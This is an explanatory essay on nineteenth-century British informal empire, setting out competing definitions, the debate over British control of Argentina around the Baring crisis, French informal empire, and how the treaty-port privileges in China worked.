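# Informal empire: extracting wealth without governing territory

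## What informal empire means and how it differs from rule

In an informal empire, a stronger power effectively controls the decisions it cares about in another society without having sovereignty over that society. Historians use the term mostly for nineteenth-century Britain. They contrast it with formal empire, which is territory the dominant power claims as its own and is responsible for governing.

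Britain practised both direct rule and informal empire in the 1840s. In 1849 the East India Company, the trading corporation that by then ruled much of India on Britain's behalf, annexed the Punjab. This ended the Sikh kingdom there and made British officials responsible for its taxes, courts and police. In China, Britain won a war in 1842 but left the emperor on his throne. It gained access to five ports, customs duties fixed by treaty so that the Chinese government could not raise them, and the right of British subjects to answer to their own consuls instead of Chinese judges. The emperor's officials continued to govern several hundred million people, and the emperor continued to pay for it.

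The contrast is not entirely clean, because Britain also annexed Hong Kong in 1842. But Dean's *British Informal Empire* (1976) describes that colony as largely a means of serving trade, and finds no British intention to acquire more of China than Hong Kong and neighbouring Kowloon. Further south, the neighbouring kingdoms of Burma and Siam show both outcomes. Both were stable and independent at the start of the nineteenth century. By its end, as the historian Eric Tagliacozzo notes, Burma was no longer an independent state, while Siam survived as an economic satellite of Britain, at least in its official foreign trade.

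### Three definitions

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, the article that made the term "informal empire" famous, Gallagher and Robinson (1953) argue that formal and informal empire differ in degree, not in fundamental nature. Their "political lien", the tie between the dominant power and a dependent territory, ranges from vague paramountcy to outright possession. Where a territory falls in that range depends on its economic value, the strength of its political structure, its rulers' willingness to cooperate, its capacity to change without outside control, the politics of intervention and the freedom that rival powers allow. They note that territories moved easily between the two kinds of empire. India, for example, went from informal to formal association with Britain and, after independence, back to informal.

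Informal control is a matter of degree, with no clear lower limit. Where it is weakest, it is hard to tell a paramount power from a large customer. Gallagher and Robinson count even the grant of self-government to settler colonies such as Canada as a switch from direct to indirect methods of protecting British interests.

In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle applies the same standard to formal and informal empire: one state must control the "effective sovereignty" of another society. The book's preface, reprinted by Postcolonial Brittany, defines this as political control over both internal and external policy. A power that controls other states' foreign policy but little or none of their domestic policy is a hegemon, and a state that merely works under limited outside constraints is dependent. According to Wikisum's *Doyle*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose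 host does not vouch for them, Doyle also separates empire from shorter-lived control, the difference "between a stickup and slavery", by requiring control to last ten to twenty years.

*Forestry as Foreign Policy* (2010), by Gregory Barton and Brett Bennett, follows Britain's search for teak into northern Siam, outside the formal empire. Britain's navy wanted more teak than the forests of India and Burma could supply. Barton and Bennett argue that to call such a case informal empire, a historian must show that the elite or government of one country exercised extraterritorial legal control in the other, dominated its economy in fact, and could strongly influence its policies on matters critical to the stronger side.

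Whether China belonged to Britain's informal empire depends on which definition is used, although Dean lists it among the three regions that historians regularly place there. It easily meets Gallagher and Robinson's definition. It also meets Barton and Bennett's legal condition and, on trade, their policy condition, but economic domination is doubtful, since even Gallagher and Robinson concede that British pressure failed to break down Chinese economic self-sufficiency. On a strict reading of Doyle, it may not be empire at all. Osterhammel observes in *Semi-Colonialism and Informal Empire in Twentieth-Century China* that even in the twentieth century China largely kept its own currencies, conducted its own foreign affairs and was recognised as a sovereign state.

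The sensible compromise is to keep Doyle's requirement of control without extending it to everything. Britain sought and gained control of China's tariff, but it did not want to decide how Chinese officials examined candidates or repaired dykes.

### From influence to annexation

Several distinct arrangements fall between diplomatic persuasion and colonial rule, and they differ in who carries out the ordinary work of a state. The table gives the typical case of each, though real cases varied a good deal.

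| Arrangement | Who taxes | Who judges | Who polices | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | The local state | Local courts | The local state | The local state |
| Treaty privileges | The local state, with customs duties limited by treaty | Consuls try their own nationals; local courts try everyone else | The local state, except in foreign settlements that police themselves | The local state; the dominant power funds its consuls and warships |
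| Revenue control | Foreign officers collect or hold certain revenues; the local state collects the rest | Local courts, subject to any treaty exemptions | The local state, sometimes with a foreign navy in the background | The local state, from what remains after creditors or other approved claims |
| Protectorate | The local ruler, often under foreign supervision | The ruler's courts for local subjects; usually the protecting power's courts for foreigners | The ruler at home; the protecting power against outsiders | Local revenue first, then the protecting power |
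| Annexation | The dominant power's officials | The dominant power's courts | Its police and garrison | Local taxpayers first, then the dominant power's treasury |

A country can move through these rows in any order and fit more than one at once. By the late 1850s, foreigners held treaty privileges in China's ports and directed its customs service, and Britain held Hong Kong as a colony.

A definition borrowed from the economics of contracts helps explain why the last column changes as it does. A chapter in *The End of Empire?*, a volume on the Soviet collapse edited by Karen Dawisha and S. Frederick Starr (excerpted by Perlego), distinguishes formal from informal empire by the breadth of the "residual rights of control" that pass to the dominant state. Residual rights are rights to decide whatever an agreement does not mention. Under a treaty, the dominant power holds the listed privileges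 and the local ruler keeps the rest. Annexation transfers the unlisted powers to the annexing state, which also becomes responsible for unlisted problems such as a famine, a rebellion or an empty treasury.

### The costs that come with governing

The liberal Edward Buller told the House of Commons in 1846 that free trade would turn foreign nations into valuable colonies "without imposing on us the responsibility of governing them". Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, quotes the speech and suspects that Buller was unusual mainly for his bluntness.

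The most visible expense of that responsibility was administration, which included salaries, courts, roads and other public works. A government also had to pay for garrisons, since it had to keep order inside its territory whether or not trade there was flourishing. Britain withheld self-government from colonies that could not fund their own internal security, as Gallagher and Robinson note, so it remained responsible for the very colonies whose security it might have to pay for.

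A ruling power also has to defend its territory against other powers, which can limit what it does elsewhere in ways a colonial budget would not record. British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, intending to restore a friendly government and leave. Two years later, the Foreign Office thought Britain was so exposed in Egypt that it would be unwise to compete with its European rivals for West Africa.

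Governing territory also makes a power liable for disorder and debt. After occupying Egypt, Britain became responsible for the country's defence, debts and development. The prime minister, William Gladstone, was not boasting when he said, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government." International law could create the same liability without an invasion. Protectorates did not at first oblige the protecting power to pacify or administer the area, but Gallagher and Robinson write that they did after 1885. British ministers responded in part by recognising foreign claims in the Congo and East Africa in the mid-1880s, in return for guarantees of free trade. British merchants kept their access to these areas while other governments took on the work of running them.

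Governing a territory is expensive, but it also gives the ruler the power to tax, so the ruler can make the ruled pay much of the cost. In India the government taxed the population, ran monopolies in opium and salt, and guaranteed British railway investors a return out of Indian revenues, so that Indian taxpayers carried the investors' risk. Whether the revenue from governing outweighs the cost varies from place to place.

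Informal control still carries burdens. Dean describes its ideal form as all the advantages of colonial rule with none of the burdens, but warns that this ideal may not be achieved. Britain fought two wars to impose and extend its treaties with China. The treaties were useful only while a government in Peking could honour them, so British officials spent the following years propping up a dynasty they had helped to weaken. Informal control does avoid open-ended obligations. A power that has promised nothing can refuse further expense, though it may lose its position by doing so.

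### Market advantage, influence and control

Much of the confusion about informal empire comes from failing to distinguish market advantage, influence and control, which can look alike in trade figures. A country has a market advantage when its goods are cheaper, its ships are faster or its credit is easier to get. It has influence when its wishes change what another government decides, and control when that government cannot realistically decide otherwise.

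The test for whether a trading relationship is informal empire is whether the weaker side could have refused, and what it would have lost by refusing. Britain bought a great deal of grain from Russia and wanted Russia to adopt free trade, but Russia refused and Britain could not compel it. According to Gallagher and Robinson, Britain then put its efforts into developing grain in the Ottoman empire, where diplomatic pressure had already secured a liberal trade policy. The Ottoman case looks more like empire, but Gallagher and Robinson do not say what the sultan would have lost by holding out, so it is hard to know whether Britain had control or only a strong bargaining position. There is less doubt about China, where refusal had already led to bombardment.

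Dean's first criterion for informal empire is the use of pressure from outside the market, ranging from prestige, cajolery and the offer of a loan to blockade and military expedition. A government can often turn down a loan or ignore an ambassador's prestige without much harm, so this criterion alone covers a good deal of ordinary diplomacy. The second criterion, effective subordination, distinguishes informal empire from such diplomacy by requiring that the weaker government be forced to give way, to its own disadvantage.

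It also matters what causes the harm a weaker country would suffer by refusing a stronger one. In 1929 Britain's ambassador in Buenos Aires, Sir Malcolm Robertson, wrote that Argentina depended on the British consumer for its existence, and concluded that Britain should regard it as an essential part of the empire. Losing British customers would have hurt Argentina, but that alone did not make it subject to Britain, and Robertson added that Britain could not get on without Argentina either. According to the Wikisum notes, Doyle distinguishes dependence, in which a country suffers for going its own way, from empire, in which the dominant power can also use force successfully against resistance. Force is probably too narrow a requirement for informal empire in general, since a power that deliberately closes its ports or banks to a disobedient government can do comparable damage. But someone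 must be able to punish disobedience, and the weaker side must know it.

The test is hard to apply where local merchants and landowners prosper from the connection, because they press their own government to preserve it and no one tries to refuse. Such compliance could reflect either willing partnership or thorough control. The informative evidence comes from disputes in which the two sides wanted different things and one had to give way.

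### Where the term came from

People described British trade as a kind of empire long before anyone used the term "informal empire". Attard traces the phrase "commercial empire" to the eighteenth century, and the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden was still using it in 1836. Foreign writers described it more sharply. The abbé de Pradt, a French cleric and diplomat, wrote in 1817 that Britain's superiority in the world's markets had become an empire, all the more powerful for being voluntary. The German economist Friedrich List thought in 1841 that England was building a universal empire on the economic ruins of other nations.

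As British investment abroad followed British exports, writers extended the metaphor of empire from trade to finance. In 1899 an author calling himself Ritortus described Britain as the world's creditor, mortgagee and landlord, and in 1927 the economic historian Leland Jenks wrote of an "invisible empire" with London as its metropolis. By then the English writer J. A. Hobson and, after him, Lenin had blamed overseas investment for conquest, arguing that capitalists drove their governments to it.

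The phrase "informal empire" came out of a tariff dispute. In 1932 Britain abandoned free trade and gave preference to producers inside the empire. This created a dilemma over Argentina, which was outside the empire but had built its economy on British money and customers. Charles Fay, a Cambridge economic historian, described the dilemma to an Oxford audience in 1933 as "Canada or the Argentine: formal empire or informal empire". Fay was a self-confessed imperialist and did not mean the term as a criticism. His informal empire was the work of merchants and shipping lines, with the Royal Navy keeping the peace at a distance, and it did not necessarily involve exploitation.

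The Australian historian Keith Hancock took up the term in 1940 but did not much like it. He insisted that economic empire was "only empire by metaphor", and preferred "Great Commercial Republic", adapted from a phrase of Adam Smith's, because it suggested exchange between equals. He also asked why political rule had followed the trader in some places and not in others. If it always did, he observed, Britain would have ruled most of the world rather than a quarter of it.

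Gallagher and Robinson inherited both the phrase and the question. They wrote during the years of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and Robinson later recalled that the prospect of Western Europe becoming an American dependency had made informal empire look different. In Attard's judgement, their main innovation was to treat informal empire as a political category as well as an economic one, in which the British state used its power to open markets and the open markets then added to that power. In November 1953, three months after their article, Fay's former student Harry Ferns published a study of Britain's "informal empire" in Argentina that still used the phrase in Fay's older sense, for an economic connection in which Britain had sensibly refrained from political interference.

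## Gallagher and Robinson's argument and the test of Argentina

When Gallagher and Robinson published their article in August 1953, most historians divided Britain's nineteenth century into two periods. These historians held that until about 1870 British politicians believed in free trade, saw little use for colonies and half expected to lose them. After about 1880, the politicians' belief in free trade weakened and they took up empire with enthusiasm. Admirers of the empire gave this account, as did Hobson and Lenin, who blamed the change on capitalism. Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that both sides had measured imperialism by the territory Britain ruled.

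Even on that measure, Britain does not look indifferent to empire in the first period. Between 1841 and 1851 it occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Labuan (an island off Borneo), Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong. Over the next twenty years it added Oudh, Lower Burma and Lagos, among others. In 1865 a parliamentary committee argued for giving up all but one of the West African settlements, but British officials were extending those settlements while the committee sat. Ministers in the second period were not very enthusiastic either. In 1888 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused to help British missions in Nyasaland, now Malawi, because he saw "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain".

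Most British foreign investment, exports and emigrants went outside the formal empire. Britons had accumulated £1,187 million of credit abroad by 1880, at most one-sixth of it in the formal empire. By 1913 the total had reached £3,975 million, with less than half of it in the empire. The empire never bought much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the nineteenth century. Over twenty million people left the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, and nearly 70 per cent of them went outside the empire.

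These numbers show that British expansion went far beyond the colonies, but not that Britain controlled the places where the money went. Much of it went to the United States, where, as Gallagher and Robinson themselves say, Britain hoped for economic mastery but failed to achieve it because the industrial regions won protective tariffs. An investment outside the formal empire could be a sign of informal empire or just a private holding of railway bonds.

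Their own explanation is that Britain followed one policy throughout: "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Their clearest example is southern Africa, where Britain wanted to keep rival powers from acquiring bases beside the sea route to India. Between 1852 and 1877 it did not formally control the Boer republics, the inland states founded by settlers of mainly Dutch descent, but it kept them away from the coast so that they depended on British ports. Britain took territory when it needed to for this purpose, as it had in Natal in 1843.

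The rule is hard to prove wrong, because any annexation can be taken as a sign that informal means had failed and any decision not to annex as a sign that they had worked. The historian John Darwin, whose work Attard discusses, argues instead that informal empire was the most influence Victorian governments could get in such places, and less than they wanted. Choosing between these readings requires cases in which Britain could have had more control and turned it down. Gallagher and Robinson provide at least one. In 1845 the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, noted that Britain had refused a protectorate over certain Pacific islands, and warned that it would not be indifferent if another power accepted one. Darwin's reading may still be right for other places, particularly those with strong governments or rival powers nearby.

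### What decides the form of control

Gallagher and Robinson argue that six conditions determine how tight the political tie becomes. Examples, most of them their own, make these conditions clearer.

- Economic value. India and Argentina were both valuable to Britain, which ruled one and not the other.
- Political strength. The United States could frustrate British attempts to turn Texas, Mexico and Central America into informal dependencies.
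- Willing rulers. British investment in Latin America was heaviest in Argentina and Brazil, whose governments cooperated.
- Capacity for economic change. Strong governments grew up in Canada and much of Latin America, but in many non-European countries the strain of expansion wore out the existing government.
- Britain's room to intervene. Intervention in Latin America became harder once the United States could make other powers take seriously the Monroe Doctrine, its warning to Europe to keep out of the Americas.
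- European rivals. In tropical Africa after 1880, the threat of foreign annexation pushed Britain towards formal rule.

Gallagher and Robinson do not say how much each of the six factors matters, or even in which direction economic value matters. Their list is more useful for deciding what to ask about a territory than for predicting what happened to it. But four of the factors concern the territory itself, which is a departure from Hobson and Lenin, who had looked for the causes of empire in Europe's own economy.

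### Why control depended on local intermediaries

Robinson developed that side of the argument in a separate theory in 1972. He asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had managed to manipulate the varied societies of Africa and Asia. He argued that local rulers, merchants and officials, whom he called collaborators, did much of the work. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, says he held that these people helped create empires, kept them going and eventually helped dissolve them.

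They did so because they got something in return. In Latin America they wanted British markets, capital and expertise. In Hyderabad, a south Indian state that stayed formally independent, the first British envoys in the late eighteenth century had to follow the court's diplomatic customs. The ruler, the Nizam, would cooperate only if he got British troops he could use against his Indian enemies.

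In exchange, local intermediaries supplied things a foreign power could not easily produce itself. They knew how the revenue system worked and whom to approach, and people who might not have obeyed a foreigner obeyed them. In export economies they also supplied votes and ministers. Gallagher and Robinson argued in 1953 that once a country depended heavily on foreign trade, the classes who lived off that trade would work in local politics to protect it. Robinson later called the white settler, in Latin America as well as in the British colonies, "the ideal, prefabricated collaborator".

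Even a power that rules a territory needs local intermediaries, because it cannot send enough governors, soldiers and tax collectors to run the place alone. A power that controls a society informally has no governors there, so it depends on intermediaries even more. This gives them room to bargain. It also makes the arrangement fragile, because if the intermediaries lose office, the outside power has to find new ones, put the old ones back or give up some of its influence.

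Bührer and colleagues observe that French and German readers associate the word "collaborator" with people who served the Nazi occupation, and that in former colonies it suggests a traitor to the nation. They prefer "cooperation" for most cases, though they warn that this can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly. They keep "collaborator" for people who helped the newcomers while knowing how much damage would follow. A possible example is Ghulam Husain Khan, who offered his services to the British in Bengal in the 1770s although he believed that East India Company officials were draining the province of its wealth.

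### Intervention, influence and finance

The historian D. C. M. Platt attacked the 1953 argument in articles published in 1968 and 1973. He argued that the Foreign Office seldom intervened for British business in Latin America. It asked for equal treatment of British traders and was reluctant to take up private claims. Platt also thought that Latin American economies had stayed largely self-sufficient in the first half of the nineteenth century, which left Britain with little to dominate. *D. C. M. Platt*, a critical essay on his work, reports his view that domestic conditions still shaped these economies at the end of the century.

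Gallagher and Robinson had partly anticipated him. They cited British interventions on behalf of bondholders in Guatemala and Colombia in the 1870s, and in Mexico and Honduras between 1910 and 1914. In more reliable countries, they said, Britain had no need to intervene because the governments already cooperated. This is a fair reply, but it means that Foreign Office inaction cannot show whether Britain had an informal empire in a country, since one would expect inaction both where informal empire was successful and where it did not exist.

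Platt has largely won the argument about the earlier period. Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, defends the concept but accepts that Britain had little control over Argentina before about 1870. This is a major concession because Gallagher and Robinson had called the mid-Victorian years the decisive stage of British expansion.

Martin Lynn, whose work covered West Africa from about 1830 to 1870, thought the difficulty was "less empirical than conceptual". According to Attard, he asked how far informal imperialism amounted to imperialism in any real sense. More examples of British influence would not settle this question, because he doubted that influence was the right measure of imperialism.

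Hopkins responds by defining imperialism as the use of power to reduce another state's sovereignty, which he takes to be control over the constitution, law, foreign policy and defence, education and information, and economic development. An outside power can take over part of one of these areas and leave the rest alone. He therefore reserves "empire" for cases where the loss of sovereignty is comparable to a colony's, and uses "imperialism" for the process of reducing sovereignty, whether or not it goes that far. This gives Lynn part of what he wanted, since a country can be subject to informal imperialism without belonging to an informal empire.

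Hopkins had also worked with Peter Cain on a larger revision, *British Imperialism* (1993), which gave finance the central role that Gallagher and Robinson had given industry. Cain and Hopkins called the driving force "gentlemanly capitalism", meaning the close alliance between City of London bankers and Britain's landed governing class. They argued that British policy served investors and creditors more consistently than it served Manchester's manufacturers.

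The revision changes what counts as a British defeat. Hopkins points out that new overseas markets raised Argentina's export earnings, which helped to pay the interest on loans from London, so the entry of American companies into Argentina's meat-packing industry in 1907 was less of a loss of British influence than it appears. He also finds that British influence in Argentina was still expanding in the late Victorian years, when Gallagher and Robinson thought growing foreign rivalry had forced Britain to annex more often.

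This reasoning is risky because a historian who infers Britain's aims from what it obtained will always find that Britain succeeded. The claim that finance came first needs separate evidence, such as what ministers and bankers wrote before they knew the outcome.

### Argentina before the crisis

Argentina became the standard test because British business was prominent there but Britain never ruled it. Britain recognised the new state at Buenos Aires in the 1820s by signing a commercial treaty with it. The foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote of Spanish America in 1824 that "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English".

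According to Gallagher and Robinson, British trade at first enriched the coast while the interior fell behind, which helped push Argentina into civil war. After an investment crash in 1827, power passed to General Rosas, who would not cooperate with Britain. Britain intervened repeatedly in the 1840s to reopen trade on the River Plate. But Gallagher and Robinson concede that the attraction of British trade did more than these interventions to remove Rosas from power, which counts against their emphasis on political pressure.

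British investment in Argentina grew from the 1860s. Argentina settled a defaulted loan of 1824 and resumed borrowing in London to unify the republic and build an export economy. British companies took large stakes in railways, public utilities, banking and insurance. In the 1880s, Argentina's exports doubled and its foreign debt increased sevenfold.

Writers have disagreed most bitterly about the railways, and Lewis compares several of their views in *Is Imperialism Good for Growth?*. The Argentine nationalist Raúl Scalabrini Ortiz wrote in 1958 that foreigners had built "colonial railways" to keep the country rural and hold back its industry. More recent economic historians have credited Latin American railways with opening internal markets to modern textile factories and flour mills. The later work makes Scalabrini Ortiz's account of the economic effects hard to accept. It does not settle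 who was in control, however, because a foreign railway company could make a country richer or poorer with or without having power over its government.

According to figures Hopkins collects, the relationship was very unequal by the eve of the First World War. Foreigners, most of them British, owned about half of Argentina's fixed assets other than land. Britain accounted for about 28 per cent of Argentina's foreign trade, while Argentina accounted for less than 5 per cent of Britain's. A rupture would have hurt Argentina far more, though that alone does not amount to control. The debt crisis of the 1890s is a better test of control because the two sides were in dispute.

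### The Baring crisis of 1890

Argentina had to make fixed payments to its foreign creditors out of export earnings that rose and fell. By the end of the 1880s it was struggling to do so. Baring Brothers, a London bank deeply involved in Argentine loans, nearly collapsed in 1890, and the Bank of England organised a rescue. In Buenos Aires the crisis helped bring down President Juárez Celman. Negotiations over the debt lasted until the Romero Agreement of 1893.

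The aftermath suited British interests. Successive Argentine governments kept their promises of orthodox finance. They resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year ahead of schedule, returned to the gold standard in 1899 and then borrowed heavily again. Two of the largest Argentine banks had failed in the crisis, which left the British-owned London and River Plate Bank without a serious rival. To meet the terms of the settlement, the government had to cut spending and raise money, so it sold parts of the state railways to foreign companies, most of them British.

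Thompson (1992), in *Informal Empire?*, saw no British control in any of this and concluded that informal empire in Argentina was "in essence a myth". He applied three measures: how much indirect power Britain exercised, how the two countries shared the gains, and whether Argentina's landed elite acted for Britain or for itself. He found too little on each to justify the term. Other foreign banks competed with the British ones, and the crash had begun in the Argentine economy. Britain had to make concessions in the settlement to get its money back and keep a growing market. He also argued that measures taken in Buenos Aires, including a plan to buy back the city's waterworks from a foreign company, did as much as the Bank of England to save Barings.

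Hopkins accepts most of these facts but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. Both countries felt the crisis, but people in Buenos Aires feared that Britain would take formal measures against them, while "no one in London lost sleep" over what Argentina might do to its creditors. French and German banks could not replace London as a source of capital. Argentina looked for money in the United States in 1892 and failed to get it. The American consul then reported that the British were as closely involved in "everything, except politics" as if the country were their colony.

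Hopkins bases this reply on a distinction he takes from the political economist Susan Strange. Relational power is the ability to get one's way in a particular bargain. Structural power is the ability to set the rules and the range of choices within which everybody bargains, through control of credit, production, security or ideas. Thompson found that Argentina did well in several bargains. Hopkins answers that London had already decided that any borrower must honour its debts, stay reasonably stable and treat foreign business well.

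He is right that a tally of bargains can miss this. But structural power alone is too broad a test of informal empire. The United States also borrowed from British investors under rules that London had done much to shape, and hardly anyone places it in Britain's informal empire. The argument must also show that Argentina could not have refused the rules. The failed search for American money supports that claim for the early 1890s.

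It also matters who held the power. Jones (1980), in *‘Business Imperialism’ and Argentina, 1875–1900*, considers it settled that the British state was reluctant to intervene for British capitalists in Latin America, and that investors did not think they were serving its foreign policy. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Lewis, that if imperialism means annexation, or exploitation in the service of a state, there was none in Argentina. But the same article, as Hopkins notes, describes large sections of the Argentine economy as "controlled from London". Jones can hold both views because London's bankers were not the British government. If a group of private creditors can count as a dominant power, the case for informal empire is stronger than it would appear from the Foreign Office's files. The creditors were able to act together in the Baring crisis, and Lord Rothschild helped to devise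 the settlement.

Thompson later softened his position without withdrawing it. In a 2008 afterword, which Attard cites, he wrote that after half a century informal empire was "still worth debating". Hopkins claims only that Britain practised informal imperialism in Argentine finance. He leaves open whether this amounted to an empire until someone has studied foreign policy, defence and education as closely as the debt.

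### Telling control from mutual advantage

Much of what Argentina did in these years is poor evidence of whether Britain controlled it, because both sides wanted the same policies. Tariffs that raised revenue suited both the government, which needed income, and the creditors, who wanted their interest. Ferns thought it "so patently economically advantageous" for Argentina to act as it did that looking for any other explanation was a waste of time. He found Britain "Not Guilty" of using political power to control the country.

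Politics after 1916 gives him some support. The Radical party took office that year, having pledged to end the old export system and the reliance on foreign capital, but did neither. The political scientist Theodore Moran, whose work Thompson cites, explains that no powerful section of Argentine society had an interest in protection, an explanation that requires no British threat. A follower of Robinson would answer that informal control works this way, by creating a political class that depends on it too much to end it. The two accounts differ on what would have happened to a government that tried. If British banks and ministers would have accepted the change and gone on lending, mutual advantage is the better description.

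The sale of the state railways is better evidence of control. The Argentine government had been trying to build a nationally owned network and gave it up to meet the terms of a foreign debt settlement, so it acted against its own wishes. Letters between the creditors and Argentine ministers could show whether the creditors asked for the railways or only for repayment. A comparison with other governments that ran short of cash in the same years could indicate whether Argentina would have sold the railways anyway.

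Argentina's return to the gold standard in 1899 is weaker evidence of British control than it looks. Thompson notes that landowners profited when the paper peso fell, because they sold their beef and hides abroad for foreign money and changed it into cheap pesos. Giving that up to please London would suggest such control. But Argentina returned to gold at a rate that preserved much of the peso's earlier fall, so exporters kept a good part of their advantage.

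The strongest evidence would be a case in which London lenders refused credit to Argentina while it was paying its debts, in order to change a policy unrelated to repayment, such as a tariff. Refusing to lend to a defaulter is only prudent, but using credit to change a tariff would be a way of governing from a distance. Hopkins describes no case of this. Judging by his account, Argentina lost real control over its public finances for some years after 1890, but there is little evidence of wider British control.

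### Informal empire under the French

In *A Velvet Empire* (2021) the historian David Todd argues that France also built a mostly informal empire after the fall of Napoleon in 1815, through its exports of luxuries such as silk and champagne and its loans to client governments. Some Frenchmen saw it similarly at the time. In 1882 the economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu, who by then favoured territorial colonies as well, described "investment colonisation" as a kind of realm beyond the country's walls, as Attard records.

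The French example matters for the theory because Gallagher and Robinson had traced informal empire to British industrialisation. France industrialised later and could not supply the world with cheap cotton cloth. But it had capital to lend and goods that foreign elites wanted for status, and Todd's account suggests that these could be enough to start an informal empire.

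## Treaty ports: access to China's market without governing China

Unlike Argentina's governments, which mostly wanted the trade and loans that London offered, China's government resisted Britain's demands and gave way only after losing two wars. For most of the next hundred years, foreigners kept the privileges they had won, in a growing number of Chinese cities.

### The wars that opened the ports

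The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, opened its coastal ports to private trade in 1684, and Chinese merchants sailed regularly to Japan. Keller and Shiue (2020) cite these facts in *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950* to dispute older histories that describe China before 1840 as closed to trade. Foreign buyers paid for Chinese goods with silver, and in the seventeenth century about 115 tons of it arrived each year. Western merchants had much less freedom, and by the early nineteenth century they could trade only at Canton (now Guangzhou) for part of the year.

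British merchants bought tea and silk at Canton, and they increasingly covered the cost by selling opium from India, which the emperor had banned. In 1839 his commissioner, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium. Britain sent a fleet, and in August 1842 the Qing government accepted the Treaty of Nanjing. The treaty opened Amoy, Foochow, Ningbo and Shanghai as well as Canton, and these five cities became known as treaty ports. It also gave Britain Hong Kong and required China to pay 21 million silver dollars, part of it for the destroyed opium. Further agreements in 1843 set out the tariff, the powers of British consuls and the most-favoured-nation clause.

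A second war began in 1856, with France on Britain's side. The treaties that ended it opened more ports, some far up the Yangzi River, and allowed foreign diplomats to live in Peking. By 1915 there were 48 treaty ports, and China had opened another 44 on its own initiative.

### How the privileges worked together

Treaties fixed China's tariff at about 5 per cent on most goods, so China could not raise it to protect a new industry or pay for a war. From 1854, foreign officers in China's own customs service assessed the duties.

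Extraterritoriality exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. Without it, a low tariff would have done little for merchants, because a local magistrate could have jailed them until they paid more. The British had wanted this exemption since at least 1784, when a salute from the merchant ship *Lady Hughes* killed two Chinese men near Canton. Chinese officials detained the ship's business agent until the British handed over the gunner, whom the officials then executed. The British saw the execution as punishment for an accident, but Chinese officials considered it an ordinary application of Chinese law.

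The most-favoured-nation clause entitled Britain to any privilege that China later granted to another country. Other powers wrote the same clause into their own treaties, so each gained the privileges that the others won. After defeating China in 1895, Japan obtained the right for its subjects to open factories in the treaty ports, and the clause extended this right to British firms, although Britain had not fought in the war. The clause also made it hard for China to play the foreign powers off against each other, because it could not offer one of them a trading privilege without giving it to the rest.

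In some ports foreigners also ran part of the city. Foreign ratepayers in Shanghai's International Settlement elected a council that levied taxes and employed police. The Settlement was for foreigners only until 1854, when it admitted Chinese residents, many of them refugees from civil war. Keller and Shiue (2014) report in *Capital Markets and Colonial Institutions in China* that Chinese people came to make up 96 per cent of its population. In 1935 the Settlement covered less than a tenth of Shanghai's area and housed 45 per cent of the city's people. Its Chinese taxpayers had no seats on the council until 1928, so for them this was something close to direct rule, although it cost the British treasury very little.

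Britain enforced its other treaty rights with warships. The 1843 agreements allowed it to keep one at each open port, officially to discipline British sailors and support the consul. In 1848 a crowd of grain boatmen beat three British missionaries near Shanghai. The consul, Rutherford Alcock, told British ships to stop paying customs duties and used a single warship to hold back more than a thousand junks carrying tax grain north to the capital, which depended on it. He had no troops to occupy the district, but Chinese officials soon produced ten men for punishment.

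### A merchant's claim before the consul

Suppose a Chinese dealer in 1850s Shanghai delivers 800 dollars' worth of silk to a British firm, which refuses to pay because it considers the silk poor. The dealer has to take his complaint to the British consulate rather than the local magistrate.

Under the treaty rule quoted in *British Supreme Court for China*, an encyclopaedia article, a consul handling a dispute first had to "do his utmost to arrange it amicably". If that failed, he was supposed to ask the Chinese authorities to examine the case and decide it with him. In practice, joint decisions gave way to a simpler principle, which Britain and China put in writing in 1876. An official of the defendant's nationality tried the case under his own country's law, and an official from the plaintiff's side could attend only to watch.

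The silk dealer therefore puts his case to a British consul, who also looks after British trade. If the dealer loses, he appeals to another British official. Under an early order on the consular courts, printed in the British government's official newspaper, The Gazette, appeals in suits of up to 1,000 dollars between British subjects went to the Chief Superintendent, who oversaw British trade in China. Suits where only the defendant was British followed the same conditions. From 1865 Britain had a Supreme Court in Shanghai with professional judges, but they were still British and applied English law.

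The dealer might well win, because if a consul let British firms cheat their suppliers, soon nobody would want to supply them. But only the dealer had to fear a foreign judge.

If the dealer had owed the money instead, the firm would have had to sue him before a Chinese magistrate. It would still have had help in Shanghai's Mixed Court, which dated from 1864, because a foreign official sat beside the magistrate as an assessor when a foreigner sued.

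Chinese property owners valued this protection. *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War* (Keller and Shiue, 2021) reports that many of them leased their land to foreigners on paper, because Western courts heard disputes over property registered in a foreigner's name. It cites a 1920 estimate that half of such cases involved no real foreign interest. Foreign lenders also valued the arrangement. The British trading company Jardine lent money to Chinese merchants against shares and titled property, using contracts it knew how to enforce.

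Consular courts were popular perhaps because they offered better justice than Chinese courts, or perhaps simply because they offered a way to escape Chinese officials and their demands. Either way, the Qing government lost authority over some of its own subjects as well as over foreigners.

### Why Britain did not try to govern China

In 1870 the foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, described British interests in China as "strictly commercial", and political only so far as the protection of commerce required. Britain's actions are better evidence, since a minister might say this to reassure other governments. In October 1860 British and French troops entered Peking after the emperor had fled. They burned his Summer Palace, obtained his government's agreement to the treaties and left within weeks. Britain could have asked for much more than it did on this occasion, among others, although governing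 China would have been far harder than capturing its capital.

Governing China's population of around 400 million would have been an enormous undertaking, and Britain had only just put down a rebellion in India that had required tens of thousands of British troops. If Britain had annexed a large part of China, the other treaty powers, such as France and Russia, would have had good reason to take parts of their own, and British merchants might have lost access to those areas. Under the most-favoured-nation clause, British merchants could trade in every open port without Britain having to govern or defend the country.

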